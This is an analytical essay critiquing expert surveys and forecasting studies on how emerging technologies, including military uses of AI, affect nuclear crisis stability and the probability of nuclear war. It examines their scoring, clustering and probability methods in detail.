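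The full text, published as the National Academies' *Strategic Issues Facing Transportation, Volume 3* (2013), sets out a five-step process. An agency first frames the problem by stating which of its functions and goals are at stake. It identifies technologies that might help, then describes each one's likely benefits, its costs and the obstacles to using it. It compares the results, mostly on charts, and finally decides whether to adopt a technology, influence its development, research it, monitor it or ignore it.

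The nuclear version keeps most of the original method. The researcher picks a goal, such as crisis stability, and shortlists technologies. Experts score how strongly each technology would affect that goal and how feasible or mature it is. An algorithm then groups technologies with similar scores, a step that is not in the original method.

The adaptation dropped two safeguards. One was keeping the full range of expert opinion, which Popper and colleagues wanted agencies to do because early consensus discards information when no data can settle a disagreement. The nuclear studies report mainly averages. An average of 3 can mean that every expert gave a technology 3, or that half gave it 1 and half gave it 5.

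The original also treats obstacles more strictly. It lists nine, and if an agency might be unable to overcome even one of them, the technology goes on the second-lowest of four levels. With a plain average, a weapon whose only obstacle was a treaty banning it outright could score 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and still get 4.2 out of 5.

### A hypothetical crisis involving the United Kingdom

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, a King's College London study, Favaro (2021) asked how ten technologies would affect a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state over the following ten years. The crisis had already begun, so the study covers what makes a confrontation worse, not what starts one. Favaro defines crisis stability broadly, considering leaders who strike first out of emotion, miscalculation or misperception as well as those who do so because their forces are vulnerable. A high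 score can therefore reflect fear of inadvertent escalation, deliberate escalation or both.

Favaro started with 21 technologies from a smaller pilot study and narrowed them to a shortlist using five categories. Four came from the nuclear analyst James Acton: precise conventional weapons, non-nuclear attacks on NC3, interceptors and information-gathering systems. The fifth came from Rebecca Hersman's idea of "wormhole" escalation, in which a conflict jumps from a low level, such as disinformation, to a strategic one without passing through the stages in between. Specialists then criticised the list at a workshop.

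The list includes only technologies that somebody already thought likely to matter, so high scores on it are weak evidence about new military technology in general. In *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, a short article answering early reactions to the study, Favaro (2021) concedes that the term "emerging technologies" is vague but defends it as a label that policymakers use. Favaro adds that the term describes a community of experts and a literature better than it describes a fixed set of technologies.

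Sixty-one people completed the exercise in January and February 2021. Of these, 58 per cent described themselves as belonging to the policy world and 42 per cent to science and technology. Favaro recruited them through personal contacts and colleagues, and asked them to score only the technologies they knew well. Most scored fewer than half of the technologies on the list. The average number scored was 3.8, and the most common was three.

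The 61 experts scored an average of 3.8 technologies each, which makes about 232 sets of scores, or roughly 23 for each technology. No single result in the study therefore draws on all 61 experts. The ranking also compares technologies that were scored by largely different people. If specialists in small satellites are calmer by temperament than specialists in missiles, small satellites will look safer than they are.

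The questionnaire had fourteen questions about each technology, eight on its impact and six on its feasibility. The first impact question was whether the technology could deliver or enable a disarming first strike, one that destroys the other side's ability to retaliate, and three follow-ups depended on the answer. The other four covered whether it would strengthen or erode NC3, whether it would increase or reduce decision time and awareness of the situation, how far it could spread false information, and whether credible defences against it existed. The feasibility questions covered how advanced the technology was in Britain and five kinds of barrier: budgetary, human, regulatory, ethical or legal, and technical.

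To produce one impact score, Favaro put the answers on common scales, reversed some so that a higher number always meant more disruption, and weighted the questions equally. Favaro left the three follow-up questions out of the average because they overlapped with the first-strike question. The published score therefore omits the two questions closest to nuclear use, one on how likely the technology's use was to provoke a nuclear response and one on whether an adversary would become more likely to launch first.

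| Technology | Impact | Feasibility for the UK | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite weapons that physically destroy their target | 3.84 | 2.68 | Compress |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 | Distort |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 | Compress |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 | Distort |
| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 | Compress |
| Satellites that manoeuvre close to others | 3.58 | 3.29 | Compress |
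| Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 | Compress |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | 2.83 | 3.41 | Thwart |
| AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance | 2.75 | 3.74 | Illuminate |
| Small satellites for the same purposes | 2.44 | 4.29 | Illuminate |

The group names describe what the technologies might do in a crisis. "Distort" technologies interrupt or falsify information, "compress" technologies shorten the time for decisions, "thwart" technologies blunt a nuclear attack, and "illuminate" technologies give leaders a better picture of events.

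Favaro's main finding is that the experts considered the distorting technologies the most concerning. The reasoning applies well to inadvertent escalation. A spoofed satellite signal could leave a government unable to tell whether a strategic attack was under way. Deepfakes inserted into classified intelligence could make leaders distrust all their sources, and they might then strike without reliable information. Hersman describes how two states could fall through a hole in deterrence that neither had noticed.

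The scores support a narrower claim, that the distorting technologies rank first only when feasibility is counted along with impact. On impact alone, the top five technologies score between 3.69 and 3.84, and anti-satellite weapons, which are in the "compress" group, score highest. Feasibility here means how easily Britain could develop and use a technology, but the danger Britain faces in a crisis depends at least as much on its opponent. Anti-satellite weapons scored 2.33 for British readiness on a nine-point scale, although other states have already demonstrated them. Favaro acknowledges that the study did not assess what adversaries could build.

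### A worked example with two uses of AI

AI-powered cyber operations scored 3.69 for impact, and AI for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance scored 2.75. Each score averages five questions, some of which are one-sided. Experts could say that a technology would strengthen or erode NC3, but they could not say that it would make a disarming first strike harder. The first-strike question might have produced the 0.94-point gap, but this would need to be checked.

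AI for cyber operations would still score higher than AI for intelligence if the first-strike question were left out. Its five answers average 3.69, so if the first-strike answer was scored from 1 to 5, the other four average between 3.36 (if it was a 5) and 4.36 (if it was a 1). The five answers for intelligence average 2.75, which puts the other four between 2.19 and 3.19. The annex does not make fully clear whether the first-strike question, which is yes-or-no, was scored from 0 to 1 instead, but the order would be the same.

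The questions about false information and defences are also one-sided. If all three one-sided questions are removed, only two remain, and the published averages can no longer show which use of AI is worse.

The combined scores also cannot show that AI for intelligence makes a crisis *safer*, because the middle of the scale does not mean "no effect". A technology with no effect would score 1 on first strikes, 3 on NC3 and on decision time (the midpoint between better and worse) and 1 on false information. The defence question hardly applies to such a technology, so its score there could be anything from 1 to 5, and its average would be between 1.8 and 2.6. AI for intelligence scored 2.75, slightly above that range. The case for the benefits of AI for intelligence has to come from answers to particular questions and from the experts' comments.

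### Thirty experts on twelve technologies

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, dealt with much of this problem by asking most of their questions in pairs. One question asked to what extent a technology could improve NC3, and the next asked to what extent it could degrade NC3, so an expert could give a high score to both. Scores ran from 0 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very high extent").

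The three researchers worked at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, with funding from the German foreign ministry. They paid 30 experts, all based in Western Europe or North America, to complete the exercise in the autumn of 2021. They then discussed early results with the experts in small groups. About three-quarters of the experts had worked on relevant subjects for more than ten years. The questions on nuclear stability covered two pairs of countries, the United States and Russia and the United States and China, up to 2040.

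Four of the twelve technologies were uses of AI:

- AI for command and intelligence, which the study calls "C4ISR" (command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) and which includes early warning
- AI for weapons, from choosing targets to striking them
- AI for cyber operations, both attack and defence
- AI for information warfare, including deepfakes

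The other eight were two military uses of quantum technology, anti-satellite weapons, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons, physical enhancement of soldiers, cognitive enhancement of soldiers, and synthetic biology.

Only ten of the 54 questions about each technology concern crisis stability. Eighteen concern humanitarian principles, eleven concern arms races, nine cover how mature the technology is in each country, and six invite written comments on what drives or hinders the technology's development.

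The experts expected AI for command and intelligence to strengthen crisis stability, and AI for weapons, cyber operations and information warfare to weaken it. Across all twelve technologies, they expected six to strengthen crisis stability and six to weaken it. They were more negative about the other two subjects, rating eleven technologies as harmful to arms race stability and eleven as harmful to humanitarian principles. The title *Negative Multiplicity* and the study's overall verdict are therefore more pessimistic than the experts' views on crisis stability.

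Experts in the 2022 study ranked anti-satellite weapons, AI for information warfare, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic weapons as the most destabilising in a crisis. This mostly agrees with the 2021 British study, except that directed-energy weapons were among the least disruptive there. The difference may arise because the 2021 study scored a technology higher if no credible defence against it existed, and the 2022 study dropped that question. The 2022 experts were also concerned about a different danger, that a state could use lasers to blind the other side's warning satellites or to defend against weakened retaliation after attacking first.

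The experts' comments on AI are more useful than the labels. They suggested that AI for command and intelligence might reduce the risk of *inadvertent* escalation by giving leaders a clearer picture of the situation. Neither study comes closer than this to addressing whether AI affects that risk. The experts said the benefit would depend on who has the technology and whether it works as expected. The dangers they named were over-reliance on AI output, interference by an adversary, and shorter deadlines that push leaders to use their weapons before losing them.

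The experts worried mainly that AI in weapons would help a state carry out a disarming strike or attack nuclear command, control and communications. Some thought such weapons could also be stabilising, because they could help American allies deter larger Russian or Chinese forces. The experts feared that a long information warfare campaign would divide a government's security staff over which information to believe, while an alarmed public pressed leaders to act faster. They expected a state to combine such a campaign with a physical strike or a cyberattack.

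Favaro and colleagues say that many of the effects their experts considered positive worked by improving the military position of the United States and its allies, so the word "strengthen" needs careful interpretation. For example, better American surveillance may reassure Washington but alarm a rival whose mobile missiles have become easier to find. An expert who considers only the effect on Washington will score this as a gain in stability.

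Some of the labels also look odd. The study labels a technology "strengthen" if its average score for benefits was higher than its average for harms, by any margin. Synthetic biology, which the study defines to include engineered pathogens, gets this label for crisis stability. The most likely explanation is that it has little to do with the ten crisis questions, so both scores were low and a small difference decided the label. For AI in command and intelligence, the two averages were fairly close on all three subjects, and Favaro and colleagues call it the most "neutral" of the twelve technologies.

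### How the choice of questions can change a label

Two of the ten crisis questions have no opposite. One asks to what extent the technology could deliver or enable a disarming first strike. The other asks how much it could change a decision-maker's physical, cognitive or emotional abilities, for example through drugs or implants, without specifying whether for better or worse. Favaro and colleagues do not explain in their methods chapter how these two questions entered the averages for strengthening and weakening.

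An invented set of scores shows why this matters for a technology near the dividing line.

| Crisis question | Improves | Worsens |
|---|---|---|
| NC3 | 3 | 3 |
| Availability and quality of information | 4 | 2 |
| Time for decisions | 2 | 4 |
| Situational awareness | 4 | 2 |
| Enables a disarming first strike | no such question | 5 |

The four paired questions alone give an average of 3.25 for improvement and 2.75 for harm, a net gain of 0.5. Adding the first-strike question raises the average for harm to 3.2 and cuts the net gain to 0.05, but the technology still "strengthens" crisis stability.

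A second difficulty is that the questions about information and situational awareness are nearly the same, so a system whose only purpose is to provide information earns credit for both. If they counted as one question, the technology in the example would average 3 for improvement and 3.5 for harm, including the first-strike question, and its label would become "weaken" without any expert changing a score. Favaro and colleagues say they took care to make the questions statistically independent, but in the 2021 study, which had the same aim, Favaro doubted whether anyone could divide crisis stability into completely independent questions.

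Adding a fifth score to four harm scores that average 2.75 can raise the average by at most 0.45. The result for AI in information warfare, which experts placed among the most destabilising technologies, is unlikely to depend on such details. The result for AI in command and intelligence could well depend on them, and it is the positive result that has attracted the most attention among the uses of AI.

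### How the researchers filled the gaps

The 30 experts could skip technologies they did not know and questions they thought irrelevant. If they had all answered the 48 numerical questions for each of the twelve technologies, the survey would have produced 17,280 scores. It produced about 8,000, or 46 per cent of the maximum, which is equivalent to about 14 full sets of scores per technology.

Favaro and colleagues "replaced missing values" before the analysis. They do not give the rule they used, and different rules have different effects. Filling a gap with the other experts' average score for the same question leaves that average unchanged but makes the experts appear to agree more than they did. Filling it with the expert's own average score for other technologies makes the technologies look more alike. Counting blanks as zero would lower the scores of the technologies that fewest people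 understood.

Agreement among the experts can also be misleading. They disagreed more about how mature most technologies were in 2021 than about how mature they would be in 2040. For AI in cyber operations, they gave identical scores for both 2030 and 2040. People normally know the present better than the distant future, so the agreement may simply reflect the maturity scale, which stops at nine and leaves experts who expect steady progress near the top. The researchers also suspect that offering 2040 as the end date influenced the answers.

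### How the algorithm forms groups

Both studies used k-means clustering, a common method for grouping similar items. Suppose each technology had only two scores, for example its effects on decision time and on NC3. Each technology would then be a dot on a graph. The researcher chooses the number of groups, say three, and the computer places that many centres at random. It assigns each dot to the nearest centre, then moves each centre to the average position of its dots. It repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving.

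With 48 scores the procedure is the same, but the distance between two technologies is now the square root of the sum of 48 squared differences. The procedure doesn't determine how many groups there should be, and it will produce five groups from any data if the researcher specifies five.

Favaro and colleagues chose five groups for their twelve technologies:

- AI for information warfare, anti-satellite weapons, directed-energy weapons and hypersonic weapons
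- AI for cyber operations, for weapons, and for command and intelligence
- Physical and cognitive human enhancement
- The two quantum technologies
- Synthetic biology, by itself

They conclude from this that technologies with similar effects need not be technically similar. Their evidence is the group the experts judged most harmful of the five, which contains AI for information warfare and three kinds of weapon. But the researchers had sorted the technologies into four categories before the survey began: AI, quantum, "projectiles, propulsions, and platforms", and biotechnology with human enhancement. The computer mostly reproduced these categories, though it moved AI for information warfare in with the weapons and separated synthetic biology from human enhancement. The conclusion has some support, since lasers and hypersonic missiles work very differently, but most of the grouping follows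 technical lines.

The AI group includes AI for command and intelligence, which the experts expected to strengthen crisis stability, and AI for weapons and cyber operations, which they expected to weaken it. The separate scores are therefore a better guide than the group as a whole to whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous.

### Why the groups are fragile

Twelve technologies are very few to sort on 48 scores. As the number of scores grows, small accidental differences accumulate and the distances between items tend to become more alike, a problem statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. With so many scores, some combination of them will also nearly always separate any chosen set of technologies from the rest, whether or not the separation is meaningful.

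As a rough calculation, suppose that experts' answers to a question typically lie 1.2 points from their average, and that 14 experts scored each technology. Each average is then uncertain by about 0.3 points. If the errors were unrelated, chance alone would make two technologies with identical true effects appear about 3.1 units apart over 48 scores. A real difference of half a point on every question would produce a gap only slightly larger, 3.5 units.

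The problem is probably milder in practice, because the 48 scores are not independent of one another. An expert who thinks a technology will blind early-warning satellites will give it high marks for harm on several questions. However, nine of the scores measure how mature a technology is. If the calculation included them, as the researchers' description suggests, two technologies could be grouped together partly because both were new.

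Favaro and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and offer three checks. In one, they measured the distance between every pair of technologies and found that the distances formed two clusters, one of shorter and one of longer distances, rather than a single cluster. This is reasonable evidence that some technologies received similar scores, but it does not show that five is the right number of groups or that AI for information warfare belongs with the weapons. The check also added up unsquared differences, whereas the grouping used squared ones.

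Their second check, the silhouette score, compares how close each technology is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the groups are clearly separated, and one near 0 means technologies lie on the border between groups. They report a value below 0.5 and describe the groups as "reasonably compact and separate", but note that no universal threshold exists.

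The third, the Calinski-Harabasz score, was just over 12. On the usual formula, this means that the variation between groups was almost seven times the variation within them. This is the best evidence for the grouping, but it is weaker than it sounds because splitting twelve technologies into five groups leaves little room for variation within any of them. One group contains a single technology, and two contain only two each.

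None of these checks tests whether the groups would stay the same with different experts. The researchers could have tested this by rerunning the algorithm with one expert or one question left out each time. If AI for information warfare left the weapons group in a large share of the runs, the main conclusion would be in doubt.

The 2021 study has a milder form of the same weakness, with ten technologies and at most fourteen scores. Favaro tested whether scores differed significantly between groups, and they always did. But the algorithm had formed the groups by separating technologies with different scores, so a test on the same scores was very likely to find differences. Scores from a new set of experts would have provided a real test. Favaro also calls the algorithm a "black box" and relied on a discussion with seven of the respondents to work out what each group had in common. The group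 names, such as "distort" and "compress", are therefore human interpretations added after the sorting.

### What the researchers say in their defence

Favaro and colleagues answer the broader objection that experts predict badly by saying that they wanted to clarify the expert view "with all its limitations and biases". They add that public data on the effects of new military technologies are very rare, and ask readers to treat the results as a record of perceptions and not as objective reality. This is a fair defence of the scores but a weaker one of the groups, which depend on the researchers' choices about questions, gaps and the number of clusters as well as on what the experts believe.

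They also point to a review by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020. It found that the forecasts were relatively accurate overall, but less so for technologies that gather and process information, a category that includes AI. But the forecasts were about which technologies would arrive, and an expert who correctly predicts that AI will be in use by 2040 can still be wrong about what it will do in a crisis.

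The researchers' reason for not asking experts how confident they were is less convincing. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that less confident experts are right more often than confident ones. If so, they had good reason to collect confidence ratings, which would have let them check whether the less confident experts gave different scores.

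## Surveys that ask experts for the probability of nuclear war

Scores for danger in a crisis don't measure how likely nuclear war is, so other researchers have asked for probabilities. In the largest survey of this kind, from 2024, the median nuclear expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 per cent, while the median superforecaster (someone with a track record of unusually accurate forecasts) put it at 1 per cent. A smaller study for the Carnegie Endowment found far wider disagreement, and answers to a yearly survey by the Atlantic Council have changed sharply from year to year. Nobody in these studies directly estimated how much AI adds to the danger, though one question in the 2024 survey comes fairly close.

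### The 2024 forecasting survey

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts from 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a programme of the PAX sapiens foundation, ran the study jointly. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, advertised through professional networks, and asked prospective participants to nominate two people who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would not.

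To qualify, experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. Of the 239 who registered, 171 qualified and 110 finished the first questionnaire, on risks, in the spring of 2024. Forty-one of the 55 invited superforecasters also finished it. Of these 151 people, 148 completed a second questionnaire, on policies, that summer. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires, and the experts wrote about 520,000 words to explain their answers.

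The main question was how likely a nuclear catastrophe is by 2045. Williams and colleagues define this as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period. A war that destroyed a single city of two million would not count, so a respondent could think limited nuclear use fairly likely and still give a low probability.

| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
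|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The institute had originally recruited the members of the public through Facebook advertisements aimed at people interested in world news and similar topics, so they are probably not typical of the wider population.

The experts' and superforecasters' answers overlap a lot, which the medians don't show. At least a quarter of the experts gave 1 per cent or less, no higher than the typical superforecaster. Another quarter gave 18.5 per cent or more. These high answers barely affect the median, but they would raise the average. Even on the lowest answers consistent with the table, the experts' average would be just over 6 per cent, and it is probably well above that. The median of 5 per cent is therefore a fair description of the middle of the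 group, but not of what most of the experts think.

Different views of deterrence don't seem to explain the gap between the two groups. Participants chose between statements on whether deterrence is fragile, whether a nuclear strike would bring nuclear retaliation, whether complete disarmament is desirable and whether nuclear energy helps weapons to spread. The two groups' choices showed no statistically significant difference. With only 41 superforecasters, a moderate difference could have gone undetected, but people with broadly similar views of deterrence seem to give very different probabilities.

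### Likely conflicts and routes to catastrophe

Participants also divided 100 per cent among the conflicts that might be the main cause if a catastrophe happened. According to Open Nuclear Network's summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Russia and NATO received 26 per cent, the Korean peninsula 20, India and Pakistan 19, Israel and Iran 14, and China and the United States 13. That leaves about 8 per cent for everything else.

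Participants then estimated the probability that each of a long list of events would happen before 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The median expert saw a 5 per cent chance of fighting between Russia and the United States that killed more than 500 people in a year, and thought it would roughly triple the risk of catastrophe. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 25 per cent, and thought it would multiply the risk by 2.3. The median superforecaster gave these events probabilities of 1.8 and 19 per cent, with similar multipliers.

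These answers are not fully consistent. Multiplying an event's probability by its effect on the risk gives the share of the total risk that lies in futures where the event happens. For an invasion of Taiwan, that share is 25 per cent times 2.3, or nearly 58 per cent, yet participants attributed only 13 per cent of the risk to conflict between China and the United States. Part of the mismatch may not come from errors in reasoning, because the medians come from different sets of people and an invasion might coincide with other dangers. But conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, and Williams and colleagues discarded at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 participants because it was incoherent or contradicted the written explanation. The discarded forecasts made up fewer than 5 per cent of the total.

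Three of the events are different ways in which a nuclear weapon might explode outside a test.

| Detonation before 2030 | Experts: probability | Experts: risk of catastrophe if it happens | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: risk of catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 1% | 4 times as high | 0.5% | 6.7 times as high |
| False alarm | 1.3% | 3 times as high | 0.1% | 3 times as high |
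| Accidental | 1% | No change | 0.05% | No change |

The experts' and superforecasters' medians for deliberate use are within a factor of two of each other. The experts' median is 13 times the superforecasters' for false alarms and 20 times for accidents, so the two groups disagree most about the kinds of errors that AI might cause or prevent. I would not read too much into the exact ratios, since the experts' three medians are nearly identical, and some experts probably wrote 1 per cent to mean "very unlikely".

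Williams and colleagues use "inadvertent" for war by false alarm, in which an attacker "mistakenly concludes that it is under attack" and launches. Their survey has no separate category for inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. For example, a state might lose a dual-purpose radar to a conventional strike and respond with a nuclear weapon. The survey would count the detonation as deliberate if the state understood what had happened, and as a false alarm if it mistook the strike for the start of a nuclear attack.

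About half of the experts and 60 per cent of the superforecasters said that an accidental explosion would raise their forecast of catastrophe, but roughly 15 per cent said it would lower their forecast, because the shock might push governments to act.

### Expected effects of policies, including limits on AI

None of the forecasts that Williams and colleagues report isolates AI's effect on the probability of nuclear war, and none isolates inadvertent escalation in the strict sense. The figures for false alarms and accidents include all causes, such as faulty chips or tired officers.

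Two of the listed events relate to ways AI might affect the risk. The median participant would not change their forecast if ballistic missile submarines became easier to detect, which is some evidence against the fear that better sensors will tempt states to strike first. Participants associated growing entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces with a small increase in risk.

The second questionnaire comes closer. Participants estimated how much each of six policies would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 2045.

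| Policy | Experts: median reduction | Superforecasters: median reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% |
| Fail-safe reviews by all nuclear-armed states | 20% | 10% |
| Joint risk framework for AI in NC3, and a moratorium on high-risk uses | 20% | 7% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the nuclear test ban treaty | 10% | 5% |
| US president loses sole authority to order nuclear use | 10% | 3% |
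| Treaty ending production of nuclear material for weapons | 9% | 3% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% |

The AI policy would apply to China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the 94 experts whose answers the researchers analysed, 78 per cent thought the policy would reduce the risk, 22 per cent thought it would make no difference, and none thought it would increase the risk. The median expert expected it to reduce the risk by half a percentage point, and the median superforecaster by 0.04 points.

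These answers are the survey's closest measure of how much danger AI in nuclear command adds, and they suggest that experts think it adds a good deal. If the policy did not reduce the risk from India and Pakistan or from Israel and Iran, which together account for a third of the total, it would have to cut the rest by about 30 per cent to reduce the total by 20 per cent. But the answers measure the benefit of one agreement, and some of that benefit could come from five rival governments working together, whatever the subject. They also leave out any benefits AI might have, since the moratorium covers only high-risk uses.

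The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024), a project with the forecasting platform Metaculus, did ask forecasters about AI separately, but only about when and where it might enter NC3, not how much more likely this would make war.

In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear systems for ways that false alarms, malfunctions or human error could lead to nuclear use, and plans fixes. Supporters thought reviews would also improve decisions in a crisis. Skeptics replied that accidents contribute little to the total risk and that nuclear-armed states already review their systems.

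The survey's own numbers lend the doubters some support. By the method used above for Taiwan, a detonation after a false alarm before 2030 accounts for about 4 per cent of the experts' total risk (1.3 per cent times three) and 0.3 per cent of the superforecasters'. Extending the same rate to 2045 gives roughly 14 per cent and 1 per cent. It is hard to see how reviews aimed mainly at such errors could remove 20 per cent of the risk, as the experts estimate, or 10 per cent, as the superforecasters do. Medians from separate questions need not be consistent with one another, and the researchers could settle the matter by checking each participant's answers. Until someone does, the policy estimates look less reliable than the headline forecasts.

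### The Carnegie workshops

Governments already act on estimates like these. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies put the chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50 per cent if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment pilot study by Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton, cites this case and examines whether such forecasts are useful. In 2022, Acton had said he was sceptical of efforts to estimate the likelihood of nuclear use, though not of forecasting in general.

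In 2024, thirty-six people took part in three one-day workshops on US crises with North Korea, Russia and China. They included nuclear and country specialists, skilled forecasters, and a few psychologists and scientists. Participants in each workshop considered four scenarios set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Kwong and colleagues published the scenarios exactly as participants received them, so other researchers can repeat the exercise.

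Participants estimated how likely each crisis was to climb a ladder of six thresholds:

- 0: the crisis begins
- 1: another 100 people die
- 2: the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
- 3: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
- 4: the United States uses a nuclear weapon
- 5: the adversary uses a nuclear weapon against an American state

Respondents had to give the probability of moving from each threshold to the next. They could also give probabilities for skipping steps, such as going straight from an alert to an attack on an American state. The chance of following any one path is the product of the probabilities along it. If a respondent gives each of the five steps a 10 per cent chance and skips none, the chance of reaching threshold 5 is 1 in 100,000. At 1 per cent per step, it is 1 in 10 billion.

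The results varied enormously. For one of the Chinese scenarios, the highest and lowest estimates of an attack on an American state differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. Kwong and colleagues argue that this uncertainty comes from deep disagreement about how escalation works, not from the method. That is only partly convincing, because multiplying the steps turns moderate disagreements into huge ones. In the example above, two people who differ tenfold on each step end up 100,000-fold apart. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities throughout the exercise. In the 2024 survey, where people gave a single figure for the whole risk, the middle half of the experts' answers differed by a factor of less than 20.

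Workshop participants generally agreed that an adversary would most likely cross the nuclear threshold with a test or a demonstration, and that the United States would probably not respond with a nuclear detonation. The study counts any nuclear explosion outside a state's own territory as nuclear use, even a test in a remote place, so its probabilities of "nuclear war" include events that might kill no one.

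Most participants were also fairly optimistic about what would follow. In about two-thirds of cases, their estimates implied that a nuclear conflict was most likely to stop after the adversary's first regional use, less likely to stop after American use, and least likely to reach an American state. Across their four scenarios, about half kept the same view on whether a nuclear conflict could be controlled. The others' views varied with the crisis, which suggests they thought the original dispute would still matter after a nuclear explosion.

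Participants were less consistent about how a crisis would lead to an attack. In discussion, most stressed how hard it is to foresee the course of a crisis, but their probability estimates implied much more confidence. On average, the estimates implied a 70 to 75 per cent chance that a crisis ending in an attack on an American state would have followed the path each participant thought most likely, out of 16 possible paths. For every scenario, participants differed on the most likely path, choosing between five and eight different ones.

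Kwong and colleagues found no relationship between participants' fields and their estimates, whereas earlier studies had found subject experts more pessimistic than skilled forecasters. This is only weak evidence against the fivefold gap in the 2024 survey, because a fivefold difference between two subgroups would be almost impossible to detect among 36 people whose answers differ by many powers of ten. In conversation, however, nuclear specialists expected a conflict to unfold quickly, while most forecasters expected it to take longer and said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates.

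The same noise prevented the study from measuring anything about unintended escalation. Some scenarios began with deliberate violence and others with unintentional violence, but no comparison between types of scenario came close to showing a statistically significant difference in danger. Participants debated how likely inadvertent escalation was to lead to nuclear use, but none of the thresholds isolates inadvertent escalation or AI.

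The researchers still think forecasting is worth doing, mainly because it shows how little anyone knows. They also calculated how much a 1 per cent cut in each step's probability would reduce the chance of an attack on an American state. Steps near the top of the escalation ladder mattered most, since most paths pass through them, but participants struggled to think of practical ways to make them less likely. An early nuclear alert looked easier to address. The estimates implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary's alert would come before another 100 people had died, and governments have past alerts to learn from.

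Kwong and colleagues conclude that leaders will not be able to rely on forecasts to judge how a particular decision would change the risk. They want intelligence agencies to give leaders the range of individual estimates behind any consensus figure, and they regret having used a different pair of countries in each workshop. PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026), a later study with the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, focuses on a single pair over the period to 2030.

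### The Atlantic Council's yearly survey

The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, asks a broader group of strategists and foresight specialists what they expect over the next ten years. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of respondents expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons in that time. The survey drew 447 respondents from 72 countries in November and December 2025. The appendix to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) lists 231 American citizens among them, but only one Chinese citizen and no Russians.

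The 22 per cent is a share of people, not a probability. If all 447 thought the chance was 30 per cent, they could all sensibly answer that they did not expect it, and the result would be zero per cent.

The answers have also changed a great deal between surveys. The share of respondents expecting no nuclear use fell from 63.4 to 51.6 per cent over the previous two surveys, according to Korea Daily's *More experts predict South Korea will develop nuclear weapons* (2025), then rose to 78 per cent in the latest. Aylward and colleagues suggest that particular actors now seem less likely to use nuclear weapons. In a year, the share who expected Russia to do so fell from 26 to 15 per cent, North Korea from 24 to 10, terrorist groups from 19 to 8 and Israel from 12 to 5. Only the share for the United States rose noticeably, from 5 to 8 per cent.

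Amy Woolf, a former nuclear weapons specialist at the Congressional Research Service, suggests that people may worry less about Russian nuclear use in Ukraine. That could explain the drop in the Russian figure, but it hardly explains why the figures for terrorists, Israel and North Korea all fell by more than half at the same time. A different mix of respondents or a change in the question's layout would explain the pattern at least as well. Other answers suggest greater concern about war. More respondents than a year earlier expected China to try to take Taiwan by force, and over 40 per cent expected another world war, so at least 18 per cent must have expected a world war without nuclear weapons.

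Fifty-six per cent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs, but the published results do not connect AI with nuclear use.

### Whether to trust experts or superforecasters

The main reason to favor the superforecasters' estimates is their record of beating experts and intelligence analysts in forecasting tournaments on world events. In the 2024 survey, they also spent about 13 hours on the questions, while the experts spent seven and a half. Self-selection may also bias the superforecasters less, since people who think nuclear war is likely have more reason to make a career of preventing it.

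That record comes mostly from questions that resolved within one to six months, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge. Most things do not change in six months, so forecasters can score well by predicting the status quo, and would continue to do so until a nuclear war began. Tournaments also give forecasters little practice in telling a 1 per cent risk from a 5 per cent one, because that takes hundreds of comparable questions about unlikely events.

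Superforecasters also disagree with each other. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion.

Superforecasters' group estimates are not very stable either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the median superforecaster gave a 1.8 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth (roughly 800 million deaths) by 2050. Two years later, the median superforecaster gave only a 1 per cent chance of passing a far lower threshold, 10 million deaths by 2045. The deadline was five years earlier, but that cannot account for the difference. The gap between experts and superforecasters was about twofold in the 2022 tournament, where the median expert gave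 3.4 per cent, though only 12 experts on nuclear risk took part.

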